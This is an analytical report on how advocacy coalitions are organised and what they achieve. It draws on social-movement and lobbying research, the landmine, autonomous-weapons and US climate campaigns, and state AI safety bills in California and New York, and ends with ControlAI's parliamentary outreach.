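Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that building formal organisations weakens such movements. They examined the civil rights movement, the campaign for welfare rights, and protests by the unemployed and by industrial workers during the Great Depression. In their view, poor people have power mainly because institutions depend on their cooperation, which they can withdraw by striking, refusing to pay rent or breaking the law. In 1937, for example, almost 400,000 American workers joined 477 sit-down strikes. The strikers stayed inside the factories, so the owners could not bring in replacements.

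Piven and Cloward thought that organisation weakens this power in two ways. Recruiting members and running an office take time that people could have spent on protest. Organisations also need money, and their leaders tend to seek it from the wealthy and powerful, who will give it only as long as the organisation keeps things calm. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* includes an example of the first problem. The chapter's author had worked for a peace group whose one employee spent most of his time raising money, most of which went on his salary.

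This evidence comes from a few large movements that managed to cause disruption, so it doesn't show how often disorganised protest fails. Other studies suggest that informal groups are better at creating solidarity and using disruptive tactics, while formal ones are better at attracting outside funding and defending a movement's past gains. Suzanne Staggenborg found that formal organisations in the American abortion rights movement were more stable than informal ones and could respond better to political changes. They could also spare staff to work with coalition partners.

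Disruption doesn't always help, either. Paul Schumaker studied 212 protests aimed at American officials between 1960 and 1971. He found that disruptive tactics worked better when outsiders were uninvolved or unsympathetic, and worse when outsiders supported the protesters or might have been persuaded to.

Piven and Cloward's argument applies only weakly to AI safety groups, because most of their members have no cooperation to withdraw. The exception is staff at the AI companies, who would be hard to replace quickly. The point about money applies more widely, because any grant-funded coalition has to consider what its funders will tolerate.

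A movement can also have several formal organisations without putting them under one command. In the civil rights movement, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) specialised in lawsuits, while other organisations held sit-ins and rode segregated buses. Herbert Haines found that after the more radical groups appeared in the early 1960s, contributions to the NAACP rose tenfold over several years. This partly supports the claim that radicals make moderates more attractive, but donations don't measure success in changing the law, and civil rights dominated the news in those years, which would have brought in money anyway.

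### Lobbying coalitions

The work of AI safety groups is usually closer to lobbying than to mass protest. In early studies of lobbying, the political scientist Donald Haider-Markel, and separately Christine Mahoney and Frank Baumgartner, found that groups gained nothing from working in coalitions or even did worse. David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee later reported more encouraging results for coalitions that lobbied US federal agencies over new rules.

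The early studies don't show that coalitions are useless, because groups choose which campaigns to share. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, half of them easy, with a 60% chance of success, and half hard, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that coalitions make no difference. If groups form coalitions for 40 of the easy campaigns and 10 of the hard ones, the coalitions will win 52% of the time and the groups that work alone will win 28%. If they instead form coalitions for 10 of the easy campaigns and 40 of the hard ones, the figures are reversed. Comparing win rates can therefore make coalitions look very effective when they do nothing, or useless when they help a good deal.

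A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing coalitions with one another instead of with groups that lobby alone. Dwidar (2022), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, made both comparisons. She collected comments submitted on proposed federal rules between 2004 and 2014 by groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor, and recorded which groups had signed together. She then examined whether advocacy for people who face more than one kind of disadvantage, such as poor women of colour, influenced the final rules. Working in a coalition did not by itself predict this influence, but coalitions had more of it when their member organisations were more diverse and had more money.

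A jointly signed comment is much like a sign-on letter, although federal agencies have to respond to significant comments on their rules, while members of Congress can ignore a letter. This is therefore a warning to anyone who collects signatures for their own sake. The effect of money is also hard to interpret. A richer coalition may win because it can pay for better legal and technical analysis, or because rich groups already know the right officials.

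### When diversity helps

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) asked whether the value of a diverse coalition depends on the issue. She studied 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She counted a coalition as successful if it got the policy outcome it wanted, and as diverse if it united different types of interests, such as business associations and non-governmental organisations. By this standard, a coalition of one trade association and one environmental group is more diverse than a coalition of 130 consumer groups.

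Junk expected the effect of diversity to depend on salience, by which she meant how much attention an issue gets from lobbyists rather than from the public. A technical rule about electricity prices can attract lobbyists from every energy company while hardly any voters have heard of it, and a shocking news story can alarm millions of people before any organisation has hired a lobbyist to work on it.

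She gave two reasons why salience should matter. When many lobbyists are active, policymakers worry more about the political consequences of a decision that lacks broad support, so they give more weight to evidence of broad support. Competition from other lobbyists also gives the members of a diverse coalition a stronger incentive to settle their differences and work for the coalition. On a quiet issue, neither pressure exists, but it is still difficult to get such different members to cooperate.

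The results matched her expectations. Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, while uniform coalitions did better on issues that attracted few. If this pattern is general, it might also help explain the early null results, since the two effects could cancel out in a study that mixed both kinds of issue.

Junk could not assign groups to coalitions at random, so a coalition's chances of winning could have shaped its membership, rather than the reverse. On a crowded issue, for example, a government may already be moving towards a compromise that some businesses and campaigners can both accept. Those groups then have a good reason to join forces, and their coalition wins because it formed around the likely outcome. On a quiet issue, a trade association that can get what it wants alone doesn't need partners, so the diverse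 coalitions may be those that started from a weak position. The 122 coalitions also covered only 50 issues, and those on the same issue shared the same government and political circumstances, so they provide less independent evidence than 122 unrelated coalitions would.

In a second study, also of 50 issues in those five countries, Junk looked at individual advocates instead of whole coalitions. Advocates who cooperated more actively, for instance by sharing information or running campaigns together, were perceived to have had more influence on the outcome. Spending more money on an issue had no reliable effect overall, although it seemed to help those who cooperated little. Advocates with low to medium resources gained the most from cooperation, and the benefit faded for the richest.

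Perceived influence may overstate actual influence, because people who have spent months on a joint campaign may come to think that it mattered. Still, the result is what one would expect if coalitions help their members by pooling resources. It does not explain why rich groups join coalitions at all. Junk suggested that they may want to improve their public image, or that partners may repay one another's help on other issues.

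### Measuring influence

The results of all these studies can depend on how they define winning. The Townsend movement, which began in 1934, wanted the US government to pay $200 a month to everybody aged 60 or over. Congress never adopted the plan, so the movement failed by its own standard. But it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave financial help to old people, so a researcher who asks whether the movement's supporters were better off afterwards will record a win.

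Measures based on whether a group got what it wanted, like the one in Junk's first study, have a different weakness, because they count a group as successful even if the outcome would have happened anyway. If Congress never passes the bill that the June 2026 letter opposed, all of the signers will have got what they asked for, but most bills in Congress fail regardless. Groups that defend existing policy will therefore tend to look more effective than groups that want something new, even if they persuade nobody.

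Asking the decision-makers doesn't solve the problem, because officials dislike admitting that pressure moved them. When the historian Melvin Small interviewed former US officials about the Vietnam War protests, he asked what they had noticed about the antiwar movement and avoided asking whether the protests had affected their decisions. Advocates have the opposite bias, since their funders want to hear about victories.

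A single movement can look effective or ineffective depending on what a researcher counts. Doug McAdam and Yang Su found that violence by antiwar demonstrators was followed by more votes for peace in Congress but fewer votes on the war altogether.

### What carries over to AI policy

None of these studies examined AI, so applying their results means assuming that AI policy works in a broadly similar way. That assumption is most reasonable for the findings about demands. In Gamson's data and most of the reanalyses, groups did better when they had specific, limited goals and did not try to displace their opponents. SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law, fits that description. PauseAI's demand for a halt would not displace anyone, but it threatens the companies' main business and would probably meet the same kind of resistance as an attempt to displace them. The findings help predict which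 demands are easier to win, but they have no bearing on which policy would make AI safer.

The findings about bureaucracy and centralisation are harder to apply to coalitions, because they concern single organisations. A focused campaign with a steering group, a budget and its own staff is fairly similar to one of Gamson's centralised groups, but a letter with 130 signatures isn't like any of them. Splits also have different effects. When a faction left one of Gamson's groups, the group lost members and money, whereas a loose network may lose only a name when an organisation leaves. A small campaign is at greater risk, because one of three sponsors might take a third of the staff with it.

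Junk's results offer the most specific advice, if her European pattern also holds in the United States, where campaign money matters much more and parties have less control over legislators. They suggest that a coalition should first find out how many lobbyists are working on its issue. Federal preemption has attracted organised groups on both sides, so a mixed alliance of unions, parents' groups and businesses is probably a good choice there. The definition of a reportable safety incident may attract only a few specialists, even when AI is constantly in the news. A handful of like-minded groups may do better alone on such a question than with partners who need months to agree on a position.

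The number of lobbyists can also change while a bill is before the legislature. A technical proposal may get little attention in committee and then alarm an entire industry before the final vote. A small coalition would then have to recruit very different allies in a few weeks. Keeping in touch with those allies from the start, without giving them a veto over the text, would be easier.

If groups win mainly during crises, as Goldstone's work suggests, an AI safety coalition might gain more from still having a staff and a finished bill after a serious accident than from having the best structure beforehand. This assumes that an AI accident would make new laws possible, as the depressions and wars in his data did. The strategy also favours organisations that can pay their staff through uneventful years.

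## What do earlier campaigns on landmines, autonomous weapons and climate show?

Studies of many campaigns can show which structures tend to go with success, but they reveal little about how a structure contributes to it. Three well-documented campaigns provide some of that detail. Opponents of landmines got a treaty in five years. Opponents of autonomous weapons organised in much the same way, and after thirteen years they have an agreement to draft rules that may turn out to be voluntary. In the United States, large companies and environmental groups negotiated a detailed climate plan together, but it failed in the Senate.

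| | International Campaign to Ban Landmines | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | US Climate Action Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Over 1,000 groups in over 60 countries (1997) | About 160 groups in 66 countries (2020) | More than two dozen companies and a few large environmental groups |
| Who decided | A steering committee and regular meetings set the strategy; members chose their own activities | A steering committee of member groups | The heads of the member organisations, by negotiation |
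| Demand | Ban one weapon | Ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest | Pass a detailed plan to limit carbon emissions |
| Result | 121 governments signed a treaty in December 1997 | Governments agreed in November 2026 to draft rules by 2028 | The House passed a bill in 2009; Senate leaders gave up in 2010 |
| Explanations other than structure | The end of the Cold War, Canada's initiative, no veto | A veto for every government, a harder subject | Republican opposition, the recession, the Senate's 60-vote rule |

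### The landmine campaign

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. According to *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a profile on the Nobel Prize website, the six became the campaign's steering committee in 1993. The committee later added groups from heavily mined countries such as Afghanistan and Cambodia. The campaign wanted a ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring mines that target people. It also asked for more money to clear mines and help the injured, which no member had reason to oppose.

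Jody Williams coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, Williams (1999) called the campaign's loose structure a core strength. Members met regularly to agree on strategy and joint actions, but each group otherwise worked in whatever way suited its own country and mandate. The campaign deliberately had no central office, because members could have left the work to one. This structure was meant to discourage free-riding without the rewards and penalties Olson described. The campaign had over 1,200 members by 1999, but Williams did not report how many of them contributed much, and Olson would have expected the founders to do most of the work.

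The landmine campaign worked hard to keep its members informed, mostly by fax and post until 1996. It often heard of developments before governments did, so governments came to it for information. It could therefore negotiate with officials in a way that Gerlach thought loose networks could not.

The campaigners first tried the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. When a review conference ended in May 1996 without a ban, Canada offered to host a meeting of governments that wanted one. At that meeting, in October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to negotiate a treaty within a year. Williams recalled that even governments that sincerely wanted a ban were horrified.

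The negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States attended, tried to weaken the text and did not sign it.

Williams gave the campaign only part of the credit for the treaty. She thought the end of the Cold War had made governments more willing to discuss how wars harm civilians, and that requiring consensus would have severely weakened the treaty. In her view, the campaign and the sympathetic governments needed each other. As the campaign's coordinator, she had reason to exaggerate its importance, so her emphasis on the governments' part is fairly convincing. If she is right, it is difficult to say how much the campaign's structure contributed.

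The Mine Ban Treaty has had large practical effects even though several major powers never joined. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) reports that the treaty's member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, and Ukraine suspended it, all citing national security. The five that left border Russia, which is not bound by the treaty.

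### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets using data from its sensors, without a person's approval for each attack. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign against such weapons, launched outside the British parliament in April 2013 with a structure like the landmine campaign's. Its main decision-making body is a committee of member organisations, according to its *Steering Committee* page. Human Rights Watch, which chairs the landmine campaign, coordinated Stop Killer Robots until 2021, and groups such as Mines Action Canada have worked on both.

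In 2014, governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention that had failed to ban landmines. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, most governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The conference agreed only to ten days of further talks.

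Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. By May 2025 more than 120 countries favoured negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), and 96 sent officials to the Assembly's first meeting on the subject. The International Human Rights Clinic noted that opponents prevented a second round of these consultations in 2026. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution which, like a sign-on letter, commits its supporters to very little. It encouraged the convention's members to finish their discussions with a view to negotiating later.

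The next review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the campaign and two of its leading members asked governments to negotiate a binding agreement within one year. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

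On November 21 the conference agreed on a compromise. Government experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that all 128 members of the convention had to agree. They will also have to agree on the draft, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian.

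The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are reasonable. The 2021 conference asked governments only to consider proposals, and now they have to produce a written text. But no government has yet given up a weapon because of these talks, and those that objected in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

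### Why the two disarmament campaigns had different results

Opposition from major military powers alone does not explain the difference, because most of the same powers stayed out of the landmine treaty. In Oslo they could refuse to join but could not stop other countries from agreeing to the treaty, whereas in Geneva a single objection was enough to block an agreement.

Governments can still reach agreement under a consensus rule. They banned blinding laser weapons under the same convention in 1995, after the United States dropped its opposition. The rule matters most when a powerful country is determined to object. In 2026 the main objector was Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept, and Antena 3 listed China among the countries that supported a new agreement or were open to one.

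Campaigners against autonomous weapons could have pushed harder to move the talks elsewhere. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that campaigners against landmines left the convention after one failed conference, and those against cluster bombs later did the same. Opponents of autonomous weapons stayed through the failures of 2016 and 2021. Human Rights Watch had suggested an independent process by 2021, but nobody had started one by the 2026 conference.

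One obstacle is finding a government to host the negotiations. *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) noted that the campaign against autonomous weapons had no government sponsor comparable to Canada. By 2026 seven governments were prepared to propose negotiations, but none had yet taken a risk like the one Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, took over landmines.

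A treaty on autonomous weapons without the objectors might achieve less than the landmine treaty did. The United States, Russia and Israel are major arms producers, and a treaty they had not joined would probably leave them free to build what they like. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told KPBS that even criminal groups can easily buy or make some autonomous weapons. If so, a treaty among smaller countries could still do some good by restricting sales. But the recent departures from the landmine treaty suggest that members might leave if they came to fear a neighbour outside it.

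Autonomous weapons were also a harder subject to campaign on from the start. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen pointed out that in 2013 there were no identifiable victims, that the technology was too complicated for a simple message, and that some humanitarian experts thought robots might harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. Armed drones now kill many civilians, so the lack of victims has become less of a problem. But people still control most of those drones remotely, so campaigners have to explain why removing the person would make matters worse. Their demand is also more complicated, because a government can easily tell whether it has an anti-personnel mine, but a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others has to define which weapons belong in each group.

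Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen asked why anyone chose such an unpromising target. They compared six disarmament campaigns and found that much the same organisations and individuals ran them. People who have worked together already trust one another and know the relevant law and diplomatic procedures, so a new campaign takes them less effort. They also compete to be first on a new issue, and sometimes start a campaign without the money or political support it needs. This explains why the two campaigns look so similar, but it doesn't show that a different structure would have produced a treaty.

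Advocates of AI safety laws face a comparable choice of where to campaign. A federal law usually needs 60 votes in the US Senate, while California's legislature passes most bills, including SB 53, by simple majority. A state law has a narrower scope, but an AI company that does business in California can't opt out of it the way Russia stayed out of the landmine treaty. The weakness of relying on state laws is that federal law can preempt them.

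### The US Climate Action Partnership

The US Climate Action Partnership, Dodyk's example of a compromise between companies and environmental groups, tried to win over likely opponents in advance. It went public in January 2007 to push for a "cap-and-trade" law, under which the government sets a falling limit on total carbon emissions and companies trade permits to emit within it. Member organisations each paid $100,000 a year, and their heads took part in long negotiations over how fast emissions should fall and which industries should get permits.

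The environmental groups had some reason for optimism. In 1990 Congress had used permit trading to reduce the pollution that causes acid rain. The Environmental Defense Fund, later a member of the partnership, had worked on the idea beforehand with a power company executive and the Republican White House. The trading program cut pollution more than experts had projected, and at a lower cost. Both presidential candidates in 2008 supported some form of cap and trade.

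The partnership published its plan on January 15, 2009, and in June the House passed a bill along similar lines by 219 votes to 212. Supporters then needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that can prevent a final vote. Several attempts at compromise failed, every Republican senator refused to support a bill, and in July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader gave up.

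### Skocpol's explanation

In the best-known study of this defeat, *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the partnership had relied on a bargain among insiders when it also needed organised support across the country.

Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) explains that the bill needed some Republican votes, because Democrats from coal and oil states were likely to oppose it, and that the partnership expected its business members to persuade Republicans. Skocpol thought this expectation was out of date because by 2009 Republican politicians had more to fear from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and the wealthy groups that encouraged it than they had to gain from pleasing company directors.

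She also thought the bargain was lopsided. A company could negotiate the most favourable bill possible inside the partnership while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups could not demand a stricter bill in public without breaking the agreement, and some of their leaders had built their careers on cooperation with business. They needed an agreement more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions, such as more free permits for polluters.

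The campaign did spend heavily on reaching the public. The Alliance for Climate Protection, led by former vice president Al Gore, had about $80–100 million a year, and Clean Energy Works sent about 200 organisers to 28 states. Skocpol complained that these campaigns spent most of their money on vague advertisements about green jobs, and that their supporters had no part in shaping the bill. People who had never discussed the bill's contents were unlikely to fight for it.

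She contrasted this with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups that supported President Obama's health reform. It had about $47 million over two years, much less than the climate campaigns had. The coalition expected each organisation on its steering committee to provide two staff and at least $500,000 in money or other resources. These organisations agreed on detailed goals, and the committee planned contracts that would hold a lead organisation in each state to its promises.

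This arrangement let the coalition press members of Congress in their own districts. The coalition wanted a public insurance plan to compete with private insurers. When that could not pass, it dropped the demand and kept campaigning for the rest of the bill, which became law in March 2010. Skocpol believed that without such pressure from outside Washington, Congress would have abandoned health reform too.

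### Replies to Skocpol

Many supporters of cap and trade blamed the bill's failure on the recession or said that President Obama had not tried hard enough. Skocpol noted that these explanations conflict, since the first implies that the bill could never have passed and the second that it nearly did. Health reform passed during the same recession, so the economy alone can't have made major legislation impossible.

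The climate writer Joe Romm argued that the bill had 51 votes in the Senate and that Obama could have used reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out this procedure for climate legislation. This is strong evidence against Romm's view, because the Democrats would have needed many of those senators.

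Eric Pooley, a journalist who had followed the partnership closely and later joined the Environmental Defense Fund, thought the plan might have been good but poorly executed. Skocpol responded that the plan itself was bad. The earlier votes partly support her. In 2008 a similar bill got 48 votes in the Senate, and its supporters claimed that six absent senators would have backed it too. Even those six would have left it six short of the 60 votes it needed. The 2008 elections brought in more Democrats, but the plan depended on converting Republicans, which left little room for error.

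A more sympathetic reply, Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, agreed with her that the root cause was the radicalisation of the conservative movement, but added that plenty of people besides environmentalists had failed to foresee it. This is a fair defence of the partnership's judgement. But if Republican opposition was that strong, a better-organised climate coalition might also have lost, which is a problem for Skocpol's argument.

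Skocpol makes a convincing case that the partnership misjudged how much influence companies had over Republicans, but it is much less certain that a national network would have won the missing votes. Her comparison with health reform doesn't settle that question because, as she acknowledged, the two subjects differed in many ways. Health reform had been a Democratic priority for decades, and the party could pass it without any Republican votes, so the bill needed pressure on Democrats in their own districts. Climate policy, by contrast, divided Democrats by region. Skocpol also reported that the Washington insiders she and a colleague interviewed had dismissed the health coalition's efforts, though she thought they were wrong.

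### How much three cases can prove

The campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons had similar structures but very different results, so a large membership with a steering committee does not guarantee a treaty. That structure is not always necessary either, since governments banned blinding lasers after a smaller and less coordinated effort.

The three cases cannot prove that structure affected the results. A test would need a second landmine campaign with the same demand and the same friendly governments but a different structure, and there wasn't one. The landmine and killer-robot campaigns differed in the weapon, the voting rule, the sponsor and relations between the major powers. The climate partnership differed from both in nearly every respect, including its country and the involvement of companies with money at stake.

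These three campaigns are also a poor sample. People still discuss them because one won a Nobel Prize, one concerns a frightening new technology and one was a famous defeat. Campaigns that copied the landmine model and then faded receive much less study. Because the landmine and autonomous weapons campaigns shared staff and methods, they provide less evidence than two independent cases would.

Whether a campaign seems to have succeeded depends on when one judges it. The landmine campaign looked like a failure in May 1996, just after a setback at a major conference, while the climate partnership looked like a success in July 2009, just after it won a vote in the House. The killer-robot campaign may still get a binding treaty in 2028.

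Many of the accounts come from people who were involved. Williams coordinated the landmine campaign, Human Rights Watch helped lead both disarmament campaigns, and Pooley went to work for one of the climate partnership's members. Skocpol was an outsider, but when she chose health reform for her comparison, she already knew it had succeeded.

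## What have small, focused campaigns for AI laws achieved?

California is a closer comparison than the campaigns on weapons and climate. In 2024 and 2025, state senator Scott Wiener carried two bills on the risks of the most advanced AI models, with mostly the same outside sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York's governor signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025.

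| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led the campaign | Senator Wiener; Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice, Economic Security Project Action | Senator Wiener; Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Two legislators, with help from Secure AI Project |
| Main demand | Test the most expensive models for safety | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Publish safety plans and report incidents quickly |
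| Outside audits | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Result | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025; amended, March 2026 |

### SB 1047

Three groups sponsored SB 1047, and each contributed something different. According to *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post that draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, the Center for AI Safety probably supplied technical expertise. Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode, recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group, wanted the state to build a computing cluster for academics and other public-interest users. The bill combined this cluster with the safety rules, apparently because of a deal.

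The bill would have required developers to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the technology industry lobbied intensely to stop it (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

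The sponsors also found a wide range of allies. Their press release, which *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes, listed more than 70 academics, 120 employees of frontier AI companies, 180 artists and several large unions. Elon Musk also supported the bill. In the release, the sponsors claimed the support of 77% of Californian voters. A poll that supporters and opponents had worded together found a smaller majority, with 62% in favour and 25% against.

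The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, a phrase thezvi quotes in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*.

Supporters did not believe the first reason, because nobody had been asking California to regulate smaller models. They suspected that Newsom was listening to wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. They had no proof. But Newsom signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models, so his objection to that approach can't have been decisive.

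### SB 53

After the veto of SB 1047, some supporters wanted to join a much larger alliance behind a bill that would also deal with unions' and actors' concerns. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, suggested splitting it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules. SB 53 is much closer to Ball's suggestion.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a working group on AI. In its June 2025 report, the group called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the report, according to Encode AI. Encode helped organise a letter to the governor from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups. The Secure AI Project, which develops and promotes state bills on AI safety, had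 replaced the Center for AI Safety among the sponsors.

The sponsors gave up a good deal besides audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists amendments that:

- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm
- let companies report the risks of models they use internally to the state in confidence, instead of publishing their assessments
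- stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

After these concessions, two business groups still opposed the bill at the September hearing, and three more opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. But Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step".

### How much did organisation matter in California?

The way the groups organised hardly changed between the two bills. Wiener and a few sponsors ran both campaigns, and two of the three sponsors were the same, counting Economic Security's national and Californian bodies as one. The final Senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as the vote on SB 1047. The losing campaign, for SB 1047, also had the more impressive list of supporters. Going by Junk's European results, it should have had an advantage, because it was a diverse coalition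 on an issue that attracted many lobbyists.

The votes on SB 53 are another reason to think that content mattered more. The Senate first passed the bill 37 to 0, before Wiener added the transparency requirements. In September, eight senators voted against the stronger version, although the same people were running the campaign.

Newsom also had more reason to sign because his own working group had recommended the main provisions, so a second veto would have meant rejecting advice he had asked for. This is hard to separate from the effect of the narrower content, much of which came from the working group. Together, these two factors explain the different result better than any change in organisation does. The comparison can't isolate their effect, though, because other things changed too, including the position of Anthropic, which had been more cautious about SB 1047.

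Having only three sponsors probably helped in the last few days before SB 53 passed. Wiener amended the bill on September 5, and the Senate gave its final approval on September 13. The Assembly committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Three sponsors could decide within eight days whether the weakened bill was still worth supporting, but a coalition that needed every member's consent would have struggled to. The sponsors also had the staff to try again after losing, which many informal alliances would not have had.

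The next bill, SB 53, was milder than SB 1047, although some of SB 1047's supporters had warned the industry that it had turned down the mildest bill it would ever get. SB 53 lets each company decide what its safety plan contains, and the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the strictest duties. The law could still be useful if publicity and whistleblowers deter companies from taking risks, but it is a much smaller victory than SB 1047 would have been.

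### What New York's legislators traded away

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, originally wanted to require developers to hire outside auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that an amendment removed this requirement before the final negotiations.

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill that the legislature had passed with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Industry lobbyists had argued that companies needed uniform state laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. City & State (2025) described an apparent stalemate, in which Hochul treated her text as a final offer and the legislators could not accept it. The legislators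 eventually won some changes.

Hochul signed the original bill on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The sponsors had accepted much lower maximum fines: $1 million instead of $10 million for a first violation, and $3 million instead of $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they also agreed to apply the strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California does.

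In return, the sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported strong efforts to extend this to as many as 15 days, California's usual limit, but also noted that industry got softer language about which acts companies must report. Unlike California's law, New York's provides for a dedicated office, funded by developers, to enforce it and write regulations.

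The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents the $3 million fine for repeat violations as an increase. The fine is higher than California's maximum but a tenth of the amount New York's legislature had passed.

California's SB 53 helped the New York campaign because it let Hochul sign rules that the same companies already had to follow in California. It also limited the campaign, because the industry could cite it as a reason to weaken New York's law. Concessions that sponsors make in one state may therefore carry over to the next.

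Advocates may recover in a third state what they conceded in the first two, unless Congress overrides all of the state laws. In 2026 the Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for a bill that was modelled on those two states' laws but would also require outside audits. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard in this way.

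### ControlAI's single demand

ControlAI, a non-profit that works in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, asks governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which its *Superintelligent AI* defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Its head, Andrea Miotti, thinks that merely slowing AI development would not reduce the risk of extinction (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). The group began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* contrasts its "inside game" with PauseAI's demonstrations.

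ControlAI's staff write to legislators they have never met, brief them one at a time, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage the signatories to speak in public and to act in parliament. The group had no parliamentary contacts when it started in December 2024. By May 5, 2026, about three staff had held more than 160 meetings in Britain and collected 125 signatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

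ControlAI publishes several counts, and they measure very different levels of commitment:

| Number of politicians | What they did |
|---|---|
| More than 400, in four countries | Attended a briefing |
| More than 125 in the UK and 30 in Canada | Supported the campaign |
| More than 70 British MPs and peers | Asked the prime minister to back a ban |
| 11 British MPs | Co-sponsored an amendment on emergency shutdowns |

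The number of lawmakers ControlAI has briefed has grown quickly. The total was 279 in March 2026, according to *ControlAI 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026). In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 people, counting members of Congress and staff together. Most of these must be staff, since lgonza reports meetings with only 18 members of Congress.

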